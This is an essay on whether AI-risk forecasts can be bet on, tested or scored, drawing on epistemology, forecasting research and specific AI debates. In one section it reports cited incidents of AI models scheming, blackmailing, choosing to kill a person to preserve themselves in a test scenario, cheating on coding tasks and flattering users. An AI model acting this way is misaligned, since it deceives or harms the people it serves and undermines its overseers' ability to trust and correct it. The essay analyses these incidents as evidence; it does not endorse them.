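Someone who expects an unpredictable path can still bet on that view. According to the reader who defended him, Yudkowsky had repeatedly asked Christiano to list concrete predictions of what smooth progress would look like. Yudkowsky would then bet, at least weakly, against the whole list, even if he couldn't say which predictions would fail.

Suppose Ben expects smooth progress and publishes ten predictions for next year, each with a probability of 80%. The predictions are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds of the others. Ana expects more surprises but doesn't know where they will come, so she gives each prediction 60%. Ben expects eight to come true and Ana expects six.

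They could bet on whether at least eight of the ten predictions will come true. The chance is 68% by Ben's figures and 17% by Ana's. If Ana sells Ben a ticket for $42 that pays $100 if at least eight come true, each expects to gain about $25. Ana shouldn't win just because Ben gets one prediction wrong, since even he sees only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of getting all ten right.

If exactly eight come true, that is 2.5 times as likely by Ben's figures as by Ana's. If exactly six do, that is nearly three times as likely by Ana's. Either result would be somewhat more informative than an AI win in the olympiad bet, where the factor was two. A longer list would be much more informative. If Ben made 50 independent predictions at 80% and 40 came true, the result would be about 97 times as likely by his figures as by Ana's. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, suggested a portfolio of 50 tasks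 in the comments on a post by Jotto999 (2022). The post, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, criticised Yudkowsky for implying that he had a good forecasting record without publishing forecasts that others could check. Bensinger thought that Yudkowsky would expect everyone to forecast AI's performance on the tasks rather badly over five years, and would expect more sudden jumps than Christiano would.

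This depends heavily on the predictions being independent. If all of Ben's predictions assume that companies will keep buying more computing power, they may all succeed or fail together. If they always did, even fifty of them would provide no more evidence than one. The chance of at least eight successes would then be 80% for Ben and 60% for Ana, so the gap between them would shrink from 51 points to 20.

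Ana also has to disagree with Ben's 80%. Cotra's basket of measures had this problem because, as Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky record, Yudkowsky was also inclined to expect benchmark trends to continue. If Ana thinks the same way about Ben's ten predictions, her 60% becomes 80% and they have nothing to bet on.

Turner objected that Yudkowsky's offer left Christiano to take all the risk, while Yudkowsky judged the results against a baseline in his head. Turner said he would think better of a formal proposal with resolution criteria and scores for both men. This is a fair criticism of the offer as the reader described it, but the problem is easy to fix, because once Ana has written down 60%, she can be wrong just as Ben can.

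A win for Ana would still be little evidence about catastrophe. It would support the view that AI progress is choppy, but plenty of people could accept that and still expect AI to turn out well.

### When two theories agree until the end

1a3orn had also argued that people who worry about AI could make surprising predictions that might turn out false, besides predicting that everyone will die. If the predictions came true, we would know that the theories behind them had content. 1a3orn thought such attempts had mostly failed, and found this especially worrying at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. By 1a3orn's account, MIRI put the chance of doom above 99% because of deep insights into intelligence, and anyone with such insights should be able to make other confident predictions first.

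Another commenter replied that the worriers had already done so. About ten years earlier, they had said that AGI would probably arrive in our lifetimes, that it would be a single system acting as an agent instead of a set of tools, and that companies would race to build it at the expense of safety. A third person said the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had already made the main forecasts in the 1990s. Kurzweil is an optimist, so the forecasts' success gives little reason to prefer doom to optimism.

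The second commenter then compared the dispute to one about a dog in a burning room. Someone predicts that the fire will grow and kill the dog. If a rival expects the fire to go out, what happens each minute is evidence of who is right. If the rival agrees that the fire will grow but thinks the dog will somehow survive, neither view can be tested until the end. The commenter concluded that falsifiability is relative to a rival theory, and symmetric. An optimist who makes the same near-term predictions as a pessimist can't complain that only the pessimist's view is untested. The two have to compare arguments and assumptions instead. Yudkowsky and Christiano were largely in this position, since their near-term forecasts were nearly the same.

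The symmetry has limits, however. Suppose one theory implies that the sky is green, another that it is not green, and a third that it could be any colour. The first two each rule out some colours, so one look at the sky will refute one of them. The third is compatible with every colour, so no look at the sky can count against it.

Turner put a version of this objection to Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka had said he expected AI to "look great, until it explodes", and compared predicting its problems to predicting those of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before it collapsed. Turner answered that this was a vulnerability in the theory. If Habryka spread his probability over many outcomes and Turner concentrated his on what actually happened, the evidence would favour Turner.

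The penalty for vagueness can be large. Suppose a sharp theory gives each of ten events a 90% chance and a vague theory gives each 50%. If all ten happen, the evidence favours the sharp theory by (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357 to 1, even though none of the events contradicted the vague one. But sharp predictions are also risky. If only five of the events happen, the evidence favours the vague theory by about 165 to 1.

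Habryka replied that his model would probably make the same short-term predictions as Turner's, so neither would gain on the other. If so, he wouldn't be penalised. But this is a different defence from the one about a choppy future, and nobody can use both on the same question. Suppose Ben gives his predictions 80%. If Ana gives them 60%, she differs from him and can lose. If she also gives them 80%, events can't count against her more than against him, but she can't claim credit when one of the predictions fails.

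Turner denied that the predictions were the same. He thought a group of ideas popular on LessWrong had naturally implied that GPT-4 would be very hard to turn into a helpful assistant, but this had proved fairly easy. When another participant made a similar complaint, someone quoted an earlier MIRI paper warning that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions might still not act on them. The quotation shows that MIRI had already distinguished understanding from obedience, so its defenders didn't invent the distinction to explain GPT-4 away. It doesn't show that anyone at MIRI expected a model as obedient as GPT-4.

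In another exchange, Turner argued from the rule that a person's current credence must be an average of the credences they might hold after seeing the evidence. MIRI's researchers seemed to have become more confident over the years. If they did so because of what AI developers had built, then a different course of events would have made them less confident, so their theory was falsifiable all along. If nothing could have made them less confident, their increased confidence was unjustified.

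### What Yudkowsky and Soares offer as evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite existing models. In an online appendix, they list six kinds of misconduct, which Barnett and colleagues quote:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed and wrote computer worms.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
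- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that this is what we should expect if AI has "alien drives", and that it is hard to reconcile with the view that making AI nice is easy.

Barnett and colleagues call all of this behaviour distinctly human, noting that Hitler was a real person who was wildly antisemitic. They conclude that the list fits a theory of "human drives" better and is evidence for the opposite of what the book claims. They also point out that such behaviour is rare, and that most chatbots, like most people, are not wildly antisemitic.

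S.K. thinks some of the misconduct really is alien. A persona of the model GPT-4o was obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. Grok called itself MechaHitler after being instructed not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and hardly any human employee would respond to that instruction in the same way. Barnett and colleagues had dismissed strange behaviour under adversarial prompts as a poor guide to future AI, but S.K. notes that Grok's instructions were written by someone at xAI who was not trying to break the model. He adds that human drives wouldn't be much comfort, since they didn't stop Germans from supporting the Nazis.

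Duncan Sabien, who endorses the book, goes further. He says MIRI predicted for years that models at about the current level would develop drives of their own, deceive people, hack, and pursue brittle proxies, and that this is now happening.

Part of the disagreement is about which theory to compare with alien drives. Suppose a list like this had a 60% chance of appearing if AI has alien drives, 60% if it has human ones, and 10% if it is easy to make AI nice. The list would then favour alien drives over easy niceness, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, by six to one, but it would not help distinguish alien drives from human ones. To be evidence for the opposite conclusion, as Barnett and colleagues claim it is, the list would have to be more likely under human drives than under alien ones. Most of it doesn't look that way, because a model that learned from human writing and earned rewards for pleasing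 people might well flatter and cheat on either theory. The spirals are better evidence of something alien, though we can't infer much from one odd habit about what an AI would do with great power.

Each side can also easily read such incidents in its own favour afterwards. In a comment on the post by Jotto999, Zack M. Davis said that explaining why your view is "less surprised" by events isn't much harder than rationalising the view in the first place. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing on a test before the next incidents occur. For example, they could show reports of misconduct to judges who don't know which theory is being tested, and ask whether a person in the model's position might plausibly have had the same motive. Each side would first predict the share of incidents for which the judges would say yes.

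They also disagree about what models' good behaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it weak evidence, because developers kept training the models until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office could likewise be plotting to poison everyone, but that the idea is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

The comparison leaves out the training. If the company fired everyone who failed to bring cookies, the cookies would be much weaker evidence of the colleague's generosity, but they still wouldn't be evidence of poison. If friendly behaviour is as uninformative as Yudkowsky and Soares say, it should barely change our estimate of the danger, and the case for a high estimate has to rest on something else.

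### Untestable now, untestable in principle, and false

A claim is untestable in principle if no observation at any time could bear on it. For example, someone might claim that every AI secretly hates people but will never act on this or leave any trace of it. Such a claim is empty, and nobody could do anything differently because of it. Other claims are untestable only for now, because they have consequences that people can't observe yet. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 but couldn't confirm it until 2012, when they had a collider that could detect it. Many physicists also expected supersymmetry, a theory that predicts a partner for every known particle, but the same collider has found no such partners. For decades, no experiment could decisively test either idea, and this didn't indicate which one would succeed.

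A claim can be untestable without being false. Barnett and colleagues make this distinction themselves when they compare the book to theology. They wouldn't call belief in a flat Earth theological, because it is a mistaken conclusion from things people can observe. If nobody can yet test the claim that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, nobody can test its denial either.

The thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares is testable in principle. Suppose Ana gives it a 50% chance. She thinks the probability that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone within ten years of its completion is 80% if the thesis is true and 5% if it is false. Ten years of survival alongside such an AI should then lower her credence in the thesis from 50% to about 17%. Habryka accepted a test of this kind when he agreed that it would count against his view if people were still alive in 20 or 30 years. However, if the test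 came out in favor of the thesis, nobody would be alive to use the result.

Much of the argument for the thesis can be tested sooner. One step is that training gives AI aims other than those its developers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares support this by comparison with evolution, which shaped humans to spread their genes but left them wanting other things, such as ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection acts only on genes, which contain none of what a brain learns in a lifetime, while gradient descent, the usual method for training AI, directly adjusts all of a model's internal settings. They think gradient descent is more like a person's upbringing. A child raised in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. S.K. answers that people raised to disapprove of sex outside marriage have it anyway. Researchers can investigate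 this without a superintelligence by training models towards a known aim and observing what they do in unfamiliar situations.

Another step is that developers will get only one try at alignment, because they must solve it before AI is strong enough to resist correction. Barnett and colleagues see a long continuum between powerless systems and ones that could take over the world. They put Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't wipe out humanity. They expect AI to pass through this range slowly enough for people to notice problems and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. People could bet on whether such fixes keep working as AI becomes more capable. Those bets could settle within a few years, and both sides should care about the results.

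There is no such early test for what an AI would do once nobody could stop it. The book's main warning is that fixes that work on weaker systems might fail on stronger ones. Someone persuaded by that warning can reasonably conclude that the danger is serious. But the warning is a reason to doubt that present evidence carries over to superintelligent AI, and that doubt is a poor basis for being 99% sure of the outcome.

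## Is someone with a vague position less sincere?

Someone who doubts that present evidence carries over to superintelligent AI may say only that the danger is serious and decline to put a number on it. Caplan, who called people who don't bet "knaves", would suspect this person of not believing what they say. But the fault could also be that they don't care whether it is true, have no exact estimate, or are wrong.

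### Sincerity, care, precision and accuracy

In *Truth and Truthfulness*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2002) treats Sincerity and Accuracy as the two basic virtues of truth. People are sincere if what they say reveals what they believe, and accurate if they do their best to acquire true beliefs. Someone can be accurate in this sense and still be wrong. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* imagines a villager who shouts that a bear is coming when it is really an enemy in a bear suit. The villager is sincere and has taken care, but is wrong. It is clearer to call the effort "care" and to keep "accuracy" for being right.

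Tabarrok's slogan is that a bet is a tax on bullshit. In *On bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988) explains bullshit as a lack of care about the truth. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter pays no attention to it, so bullshit can turn out to be true. The bullshitter hides the fact that they aren't trying to describe the world.

Frankfurt's main example is an overly precise remark. In the 1930s Fania Pascal, recovering from having her tonsils out, told the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. By her account he was disgusted and told her that she didn't know how such a dog feels. Frankfurt thinks his reaction was absurdly intolerant, but he can see the objection. Pascal knew that she felt bad, but she spoke as if she knew something more specific. The same complaint could be made about someone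 who has never thought about the odds of human extinction but answers "17%" when asked.

Suppose a doctor tells a family that a patient is "in trouble" but doesn't estimate the chance of survival. She has studied the test results and believes what she says, but she knows of no group of similar patients she could use to calculate a percentage. Her statement is vague but sincere. If she said "38%" to satisfy the family, she would be less honest, because she would be claiming a precision she doesn't have.

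Suppose a pundit says that AI is "heading for trouble", and picked the phrase because no event could show it to be wrong. He may even believe it. But he chose his words for safety while presenting himself as trying to inform people, so by Frankfurt's account he is bullshitting, whether or not trouble comes.

The pundit may also be insincere, even if he believes every word. Williams argues that sincerity takes more than not lying, because listeners also learn things from a speaker's choice of words. Someone who says that Mary was in Paris or Rome implies that they don't know which. A woman who tells you that someone has been opening your mail implies that it wasn't her. If she opened it herself, she hasn't lied, but you have good reason not to trust her again.

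A vague forecast similarly implies that the speaker has nothing more definite in mind. If the pundit privately gives a 70% chance to an AI-driven recession by 2030 and says only "trouble", he misleads his listeners. The doctor uses the same word without misleading anyone, because she has nothing more definite to offer. Vagueness also doesn't mislead when listeners already know that the speaker is holding something back, as with an employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

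Some vague remarks aren't meant as reports of belief. Frankfurt describes the "bull session", in which people try out opinions to see how they sound and everyone understands that nobody is committed to them. This lets people speak frankly about difficult subjects. Much talk about AI is like this, and anyone who demands odds on a trial remark is treating it as a settled view. But this doesn't excuse someone who repeats the remark to an audience that takes it for a considered forecast.

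### Why vagueness invites suspicion

The pundit's phrase is safe because many events would fit it. Suppose his listeners would accept any of 20 developments as "trouble", such as a market crash, a large cyberattack or a wave of lay-offs. If each has a 10% chance of happening within five years, and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. He will probably look right even if he knows nothing about any of them. If none happens, he can say the trouble is still coming, since he never gave a date.

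Listeners can't tell from a vague statement alone whether the speaker is being evasive. Suppose a fifth of commentators are evaders who always speak vaguely. The rest are honest, but half the time they are vague too, because they have no better estimate. Out of 100 commentators, 20 evaders and 40 honest people would be vague, so a vague statement raises the chance that its speaker is an evader from 20% to 33%. That justifies some suspicion, though two thirds of the vague speakers are still honest. The evaders benefit from this, because vagueness is less suspicious when honest people are often vague too.

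One remedy is to press people, as members of the British Parliament do. Williams explains that ministers answering questions there may leave things out and give a misleading impression, but may not lie. Other members can keep asking until a minister either tells the truth or has nothing left to say. The rule works fairly well because the penalties for breaking it are severe. Commentators on AI face no such penalties, and a demand for odds may be the closest substitute. Frankfurt finds a similar challenge in some lines by the poet Ezra Pound, where a speaker tells someone who seems to claim knowledge of the Bible to name its books. Only someone who knows the books can do this at once.

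A more lenient standard would give people credit for looking for a bet, even if they don't find one. Yudkowsky and Christiano learned a good deal about each other's views from their search. But people who never intend to bet would learn to meet this standard. They could propose only terms that the other side is bound to reject, or object to every measure on the grounds that it misses what matters. Such objections are often correct, as the attempts to define takeoff showed, so it would be hard to tell who was making them to avoid a bet.

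Vague forecasts are also hard to score. Exact probabilities can be scored with "strictly proper" rules, under which forecasters can expect their best score only if they report the probability they actually hold. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, rely on a theorem that no strictly proper rule exists for imprecise probabilities. Under any rule for scoring ranges, then, some people could expect to do at least as well by reporting a range they don't hold. Asking for a single number therefore has a real advantage, because it makes honest answers easier to reward.

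### When the belief itself has no exact value

The challenge to name the books of the Bible is fair because anyone who knows them can name some. But a person can have good reasons to fear AI without having an exact probability to report.

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives an example of evidence that doesn't seem to support any particular number. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 54% or 18%, seems arbitrary. Many philosophers would represent a reasonable person's credence here by a range, perhaps from 10% to 80%. Elga quotes one of them, James Joyce, who argues that imprecise credences are the proper response to unspecific evidence. On this view, greater intelligence or computing power wouldn't justify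 an exact figure.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes imprecise beliefs from exact beliefs that people can't easily identify or report. An offer to bet may help Ana find an exact credence that she has never put into words. But if her credence is a range, there is no exact number to find, and any figure she gives under pressure will be partly invented.

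Experiments suggest that many people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, as if they thought red was more likely, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if they thought blue was more likely. No exact set of probabilities fits both choices, but a credence in blue that ranges from zero to two thirds can fit them. Other explanations are possible, and some experiments have found the pattern to be less common than people used to think.

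An exact number can also be a misleading report of a belief, because it doesn't show how little evidence the belief rests on. Lohn (2026) illustrates this with a die in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Suppose you have seen three of the die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. Someone who had seen all six sides and found two stars would give the same answer but know far more about the die.

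Lohn suggests that experts divide their views on catastrophe into three parts that add up to one: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Probability depends only on the first two. If *C* is the certainty that something will happen and *N* the certainty that it won't, then

*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project gave AI catastrophe a 25% chance. By this formula, an expert with no ignorance who gave that answer would have *C* = 0.25 and *N* = 0.75. An expert with *C* = 0.001 and *N* = 0.003 would also say 25%, even though ignorance makes up 99.6% of that expert's view. A policymaker who heard only "25%" couldn't tell the two experts apart.

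The sceptics' 0.1% is just as hard to interpret. Lohn shows that a sceptic and a concerned expert could both have *C* = 0.0005 and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of 250, if the sceptic had *N* = 0.4995 and the concerned expert *N* = 0.0015. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe. Nobody asked the participants for these figures, so this is only a possibility. Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He concedes that the answers might be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had less practice at giving such answers.

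### Elga's case for exact credences

Elga uses the toothpaste example to explain a view he rejects. He thinks perfectly rational people always have exact credences, and he argues for this with a pair of bets on some claim *H*.

| | *H* is true | *H* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Gain $5 | Gain $5 |

Someone offers Ana Bet A and, right after it, Bet B. She knows about both offers in advance, and her view of *H* won't change between them. If she has an exact credence, she will accept at least one bet, because A is a good bet if her credence is below 60% and B is a good bet if it is above 40%. But suppose her credence runs from 10% to 80%. Each bet then looks good at one end of her range and bad at the other. If she may reasonably refuse either one, it seems she may refuse both, and give up the $5 she would be sure to win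 by taking both. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that.

Ana could avoid the mistake by always betting as if her credence were 45%, the midpoint of her range. But then a ticket that pays $100 if *H* is true would have to be worth exactly $45 to her. Elga points out that it is odd for her evidence to support an exact price if it is too thin to support an exact credence.

Some philosophers accept that a rational person may refuse both bets. Elga quotes Teddy Seidenfeld, who recalls hearing that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a certain bet. Seidenfeld replied that "cowards may be rational". Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if we treat imprecise credence as a kind of vagueness. A simpler reply is that Ana can see both bets coming, so she can decide to take them as a package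 without having any view about *H*. Awkwardly, if she turns down Bet A by mistake, she would then have to accept Bet B, even though she could have refused it if nobody had offered her Bet A.

Even if Elga's argument succeeded, it would do little to help defenders of the betting norm. Someone who gives up a guaranteed $5 is at worst being foolish and isn't deceiving anyone. Elga also allows that people with the same evidence might reasonably hold different exact credences, so a demand for a number would still produce a figure that the evidence doesn't settle.

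### What a demand for a number can do

Frankfurt thinks that bullshit is unavoidable when circumstances require people to talk about things they don't understand. A demand for odds can create such circumstances. If someone has only a rough sense of the danger from AI but will look evasive without a number, they may well make one up. Betting money partly guards against this, because a person who could lose $1,000 has a reason to think first. But people often ask for a probability of doom with nothing at stake, and then someone who is being evasive can give a number as easily as anyone else.

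The demand can also lead people to form a belief they didn't have before. Williams draws on the eighteenth-century writer Denis Diderot, who thought that our real opinion is the one we return to most often, rather than one in which we have never wavered. Our memories and our beliefs about simple facts are fairly stable, but many of our judgements about people and events are unsettled until someone else needs to rely on them. We then have to consider what we are prepared to stand by. Christiano's earlier estimates for the olympiad weren't insincere. They rose as he talked and looked up past contests, as we would expect if he was still working out his view.

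This partly supports the betting norm, since an offer to bet can be a good reason to make up one's mind. But it also means that hesitating over an offer is poor evidence of bad faith.

### Signs that separate evasion from honest imprecision

We learn little from a speaker's assurance that he is sincere. At the end of his essay, Frankfurt criticises people who give up on describing the world correctly and try instead to be true to themselves. He sees no reason to think that facts about ourselves are easier to know than other facts, and concludes that "sincerity itself is bullshit". That goes too far if it means that nobody can report a belief honestly. But a pundit who says that a forecast is what he truly feels has not shown that he took any care over it, so it is more useful to look at what speakers do.

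One sign of sincerity is whether someone can say what would change their mind. The doctor might say that she would worry much less if the patient's kidneys recovered by Thursday. Someone with an imprecise credence can also give this kind of answer. If their credence in a catastrophe runs from 10% to 50%, they could say that a certain discovery would lower it to between 2% and 15%. The answer should name something that has a real chance of happening, because an evader can always promise to reconsider after an event that will never happen.

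Listeners can also check whether a speaker changes what her words meant after the event. If the patient goes home the next morning, an honest doctor will admit that she was too pessimistic or explain what she missed, rather than claim that by "trouble" she meant an uncomfortable night. This is easier to check if the speaker gave examples beforehand of what would and wouldn't count, as Carnap advised for making a concept more exact. A later clarification isn't always an evasion. Barnett clarified what he meant by AGI only after his bet had started to go badly, but he still conceded the bet.

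A more demanding test is whether the speaker accepts any consequence of their claim that can be checked. The claim itself may be impossible to settle, but most serious beliefs about the world lead people to expect something that isn't. The doctor would probably predict that the patient will still be in hospital on Friday. Her prediction needn't be a crux, because it only has to show that "in trouble" rules something out.

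People with imprecise credences can bet on such a consequence at some prices. If Ana's credence in it runs from 10% to 50%, she should be happy to buy a ticket that pays $100 if it happens for $5, or to sell one for $60. Between $10 and $50 she may reasonably do neither. If her credence were exactly 30%, she would buy at $29 and sell at $31. Asking for both a buying price and a selling price therefore lets her be vague within limits that other people can see. Someone who is evading the question won't want to name any limits, or will name ones so wide that they exclude almost nothing.

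People also refuse bets for reasons unrelated to vagueness. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the suspicion that whoever offers a bet has some advantage. Suppose that 80% of honest but vague speakers would name two reasonable prices, and only 20% of evaders would. In the earlier example, a vague statement left a 33% chance that the speaker was an evader. The chance would fall to 11% if the speaker named the prices and rise to 67% if the speaker refused. With these figures, a refusal is much stronger evidence of evasion than vagueness was, but a third of refusals would still come from honest speakers.

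Finally, acting on a belief is evidence of sincerity. The doctor moves her patient to intensive care and cancels her evening plans. Actions are harder to interpret in AI debates, because a belief may call for less than critics suppose. Someone who gives a 20% chance to a catastrophe within ten years should still save for retirement, since they will probably need the money. Alarming talk can also bring attention and speaking fees, so frequent warnings are weak evidence of belief. Giving up a well-paid research job to work on preventing the danger is stronger evidence, although the new job may have other attractions.

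## Can questions without a clear resolution still be scored?

A listener who is satisfied that someone sincerely fears AI will still want to know whether the fear is justified. A settled bet gives some evidence because it produces a score. Tetlock's forecasting tournaments also produced scores, and this affected the choice of questions. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the sponsor, an American intelligence research agency, wanted forecasters to get quick feedback. The organisers therefore chose events that would soon be over and that experts thought between 10% and 90% likely, such as a clash at sea or a change in bond yields.

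Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions like these. Tetlock and colleagues concede that methods for improving forecasts probably help less as events get rarer, and that nobody knows how rare events can get before the methods stop helping.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A question about next year will resolve soon, but its bearing on long-run risk is debatable. The questions that matter most may take decades to resolve. Karger et al. recommend using both kinds, along with new ways to score answers to the long-run questions before events settle them.

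### Predicting another panel's answer

One such method, reciprocal scoring, compares forecasts with other people's judgement instead of with the outcome. Organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them at random into two separate teams, and ask both teams the same question. Each forecaster's score depends on how close their answer is to the other team's median.

Suppose the question is how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100, and the five members of the other team say 2%, 4%, 5%, 9% and 30%. If the penalty is the squared distance from their median of 5%, Ana, who said 8%, gets 3² = 9, and Ben, who said 1%, gets 4² = 16. Both can see their scores the same day. By contrast, it takes about 100 ordinary questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*.

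Ana can't see the other team's answers, so she has to guess them. If she expects its members to study the question carefully, her best way to guess is to do the same. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could settle on any of these answers, since nobody gains by changing alone. But if two of them know that the third always does the serious modelling, they can win only by answering 500 million.

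This works only if the prize is worth the effort and careful people expect each other to reach the same answer. The second condition is doubtful in AI disputes. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the Forecasting Research Institute's two camps still had median forecasts of 20% and 0.12%.

The method worked well in an experiment on easier questions. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price and the number of new Covid cases in India. They promised $100 prizes to one group for being closest to the truth, to another for being closest to a panel of superforecasters, and to a third by lottery. The median standardised error, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the truth group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the lottery group. People who aimed at the panel's forecasts were about as accurate as people who aimed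 at the truth, and both groups beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which also covered the range of outcomes people thought possible, the truth group did slightly better than the panel group.

A test of the method in August 2020 used questions that no event could settle. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 Covid policies would save if the government adopted it immediately. They didn't have to consider when a government would be likely to act, so their estimates avoided the confounding that affects conditional bets. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

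### Shared error

The Covid teams also forecast total deaths, which could later be checked. Their pooled medians were 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The United States reported just under 379,000 deaths in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Under reciprocal scoring, anyone who had predicted the true figure for 2021 would have scored badly. The teams' ranking of policies may have been more accurate than their totals, and later studies supported parts of it, but we can't judge its accuracy from the teams' agreement.

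A forecaster who expects the other team to be wrong has a reason to copy its mistake. If Ana thinks a catastrophe has a 20% chance and expects the other team's median to be 5%, she would expect 225 penalty points for answering honestly. Of the 19 Covid forecasters who answered a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although the difference was small on average.

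New evidence can also go unreported. Suppose Ana finds a result that would move any careful person from 5% to 20%, and thinks the other team has a 25% chance of finding it. Her best answer is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 5 = 8.75%. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information internally. If each of 50 members independently has a 10% chance of finding the result, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But large teams don't help if everyone reads the same evidence and draws the same wrong conclusion.

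Forecasts about AI show how scoring people against their peers' median can reward a wrong answer. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win olympiad gold in 2035, but the correct answer was 2025. A superforecaster scored against the median of other superforecasters would have done best by saying 2035 and very badly by saying 2025. The tournament's 169 participants included both superforecasters and experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

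The institute's newer panel has also been too cautious. *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has regularly surveyed more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public since June 2025. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to master the very hard mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Epoch AI declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated in September 2026. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). METR had published a figure of 3.1 hours three days before the survey closed. The panel's experts and superforecasters give similar answers on most questions,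 so each group could score well by predicting the other's answers even when both were wrong.

To guard against this, Karger and colleagues suggest in their 2022 report that teams also exchange explanations, which events can test. Suppose Ben reads an explanation and raises his forecast of a near-term event from 30% to 50%. If the event happens, his squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25, and the difference is added to the explanation's score. If it doesn't, his error rises from 0.09 to 0.25, and the explanation loses points. This discourages persuasive but misleading arguments. However, it works only when an event will settle the forecast fairly soon, so it can't directly test an explanation of what would happen in 2080.

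### Letting a judge decide

Forecasters can also predict what a judge will decide once the facts are known, as Marcus and Brundage did in their bet. This way, they don't need a measurable substitute for what they care about, but the result also depends on the judge's opinion.

The expert panel has used a question settled by judgment to forecast the speed of AI progress, a topic close to the dispute over takeoff. The question describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms every human software engineer and finishes years of research in days or weeks. Participants predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched actual progress. On average, the experts expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow".

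The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows how much the two can differ. Suppose Ana gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel is 90% likely to call progress rapid if it is and 20% likely to if it isn't. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. A ticket that pays $100 on that verdict is worth about $36 to her, although she thinks rapid progress is only 23% likely. Even if the panel were unbiased, with a 10% chance of error whether or not progress was rapid, the ticket would be worth about $28.

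The survey was also harder to answer because respondents had to give a share of votes instead of a probability. Under similar assumptions, titotal calculates that the best answer is about 35% when the penalty is the squared error, as it was here, but 20% when it is the absolute error. Few people would work this out partway through a long survey, and one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

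The institute corrected its report but defended the design, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which description came true, so a direct question would have no agreed answer to score. Karger added that a stubborn expert may say "rapid" whatever happens, and that it is still useful to reward him for predicting what his colleagues will say. titotal replied that a single number doesn't show whether a participant expects rapid progress or thinks the panel will vote at random. Asking participants for their own probability as well as their forecast of the panel's verdict would fix this. It would add one question, and the forecast could still be scored.

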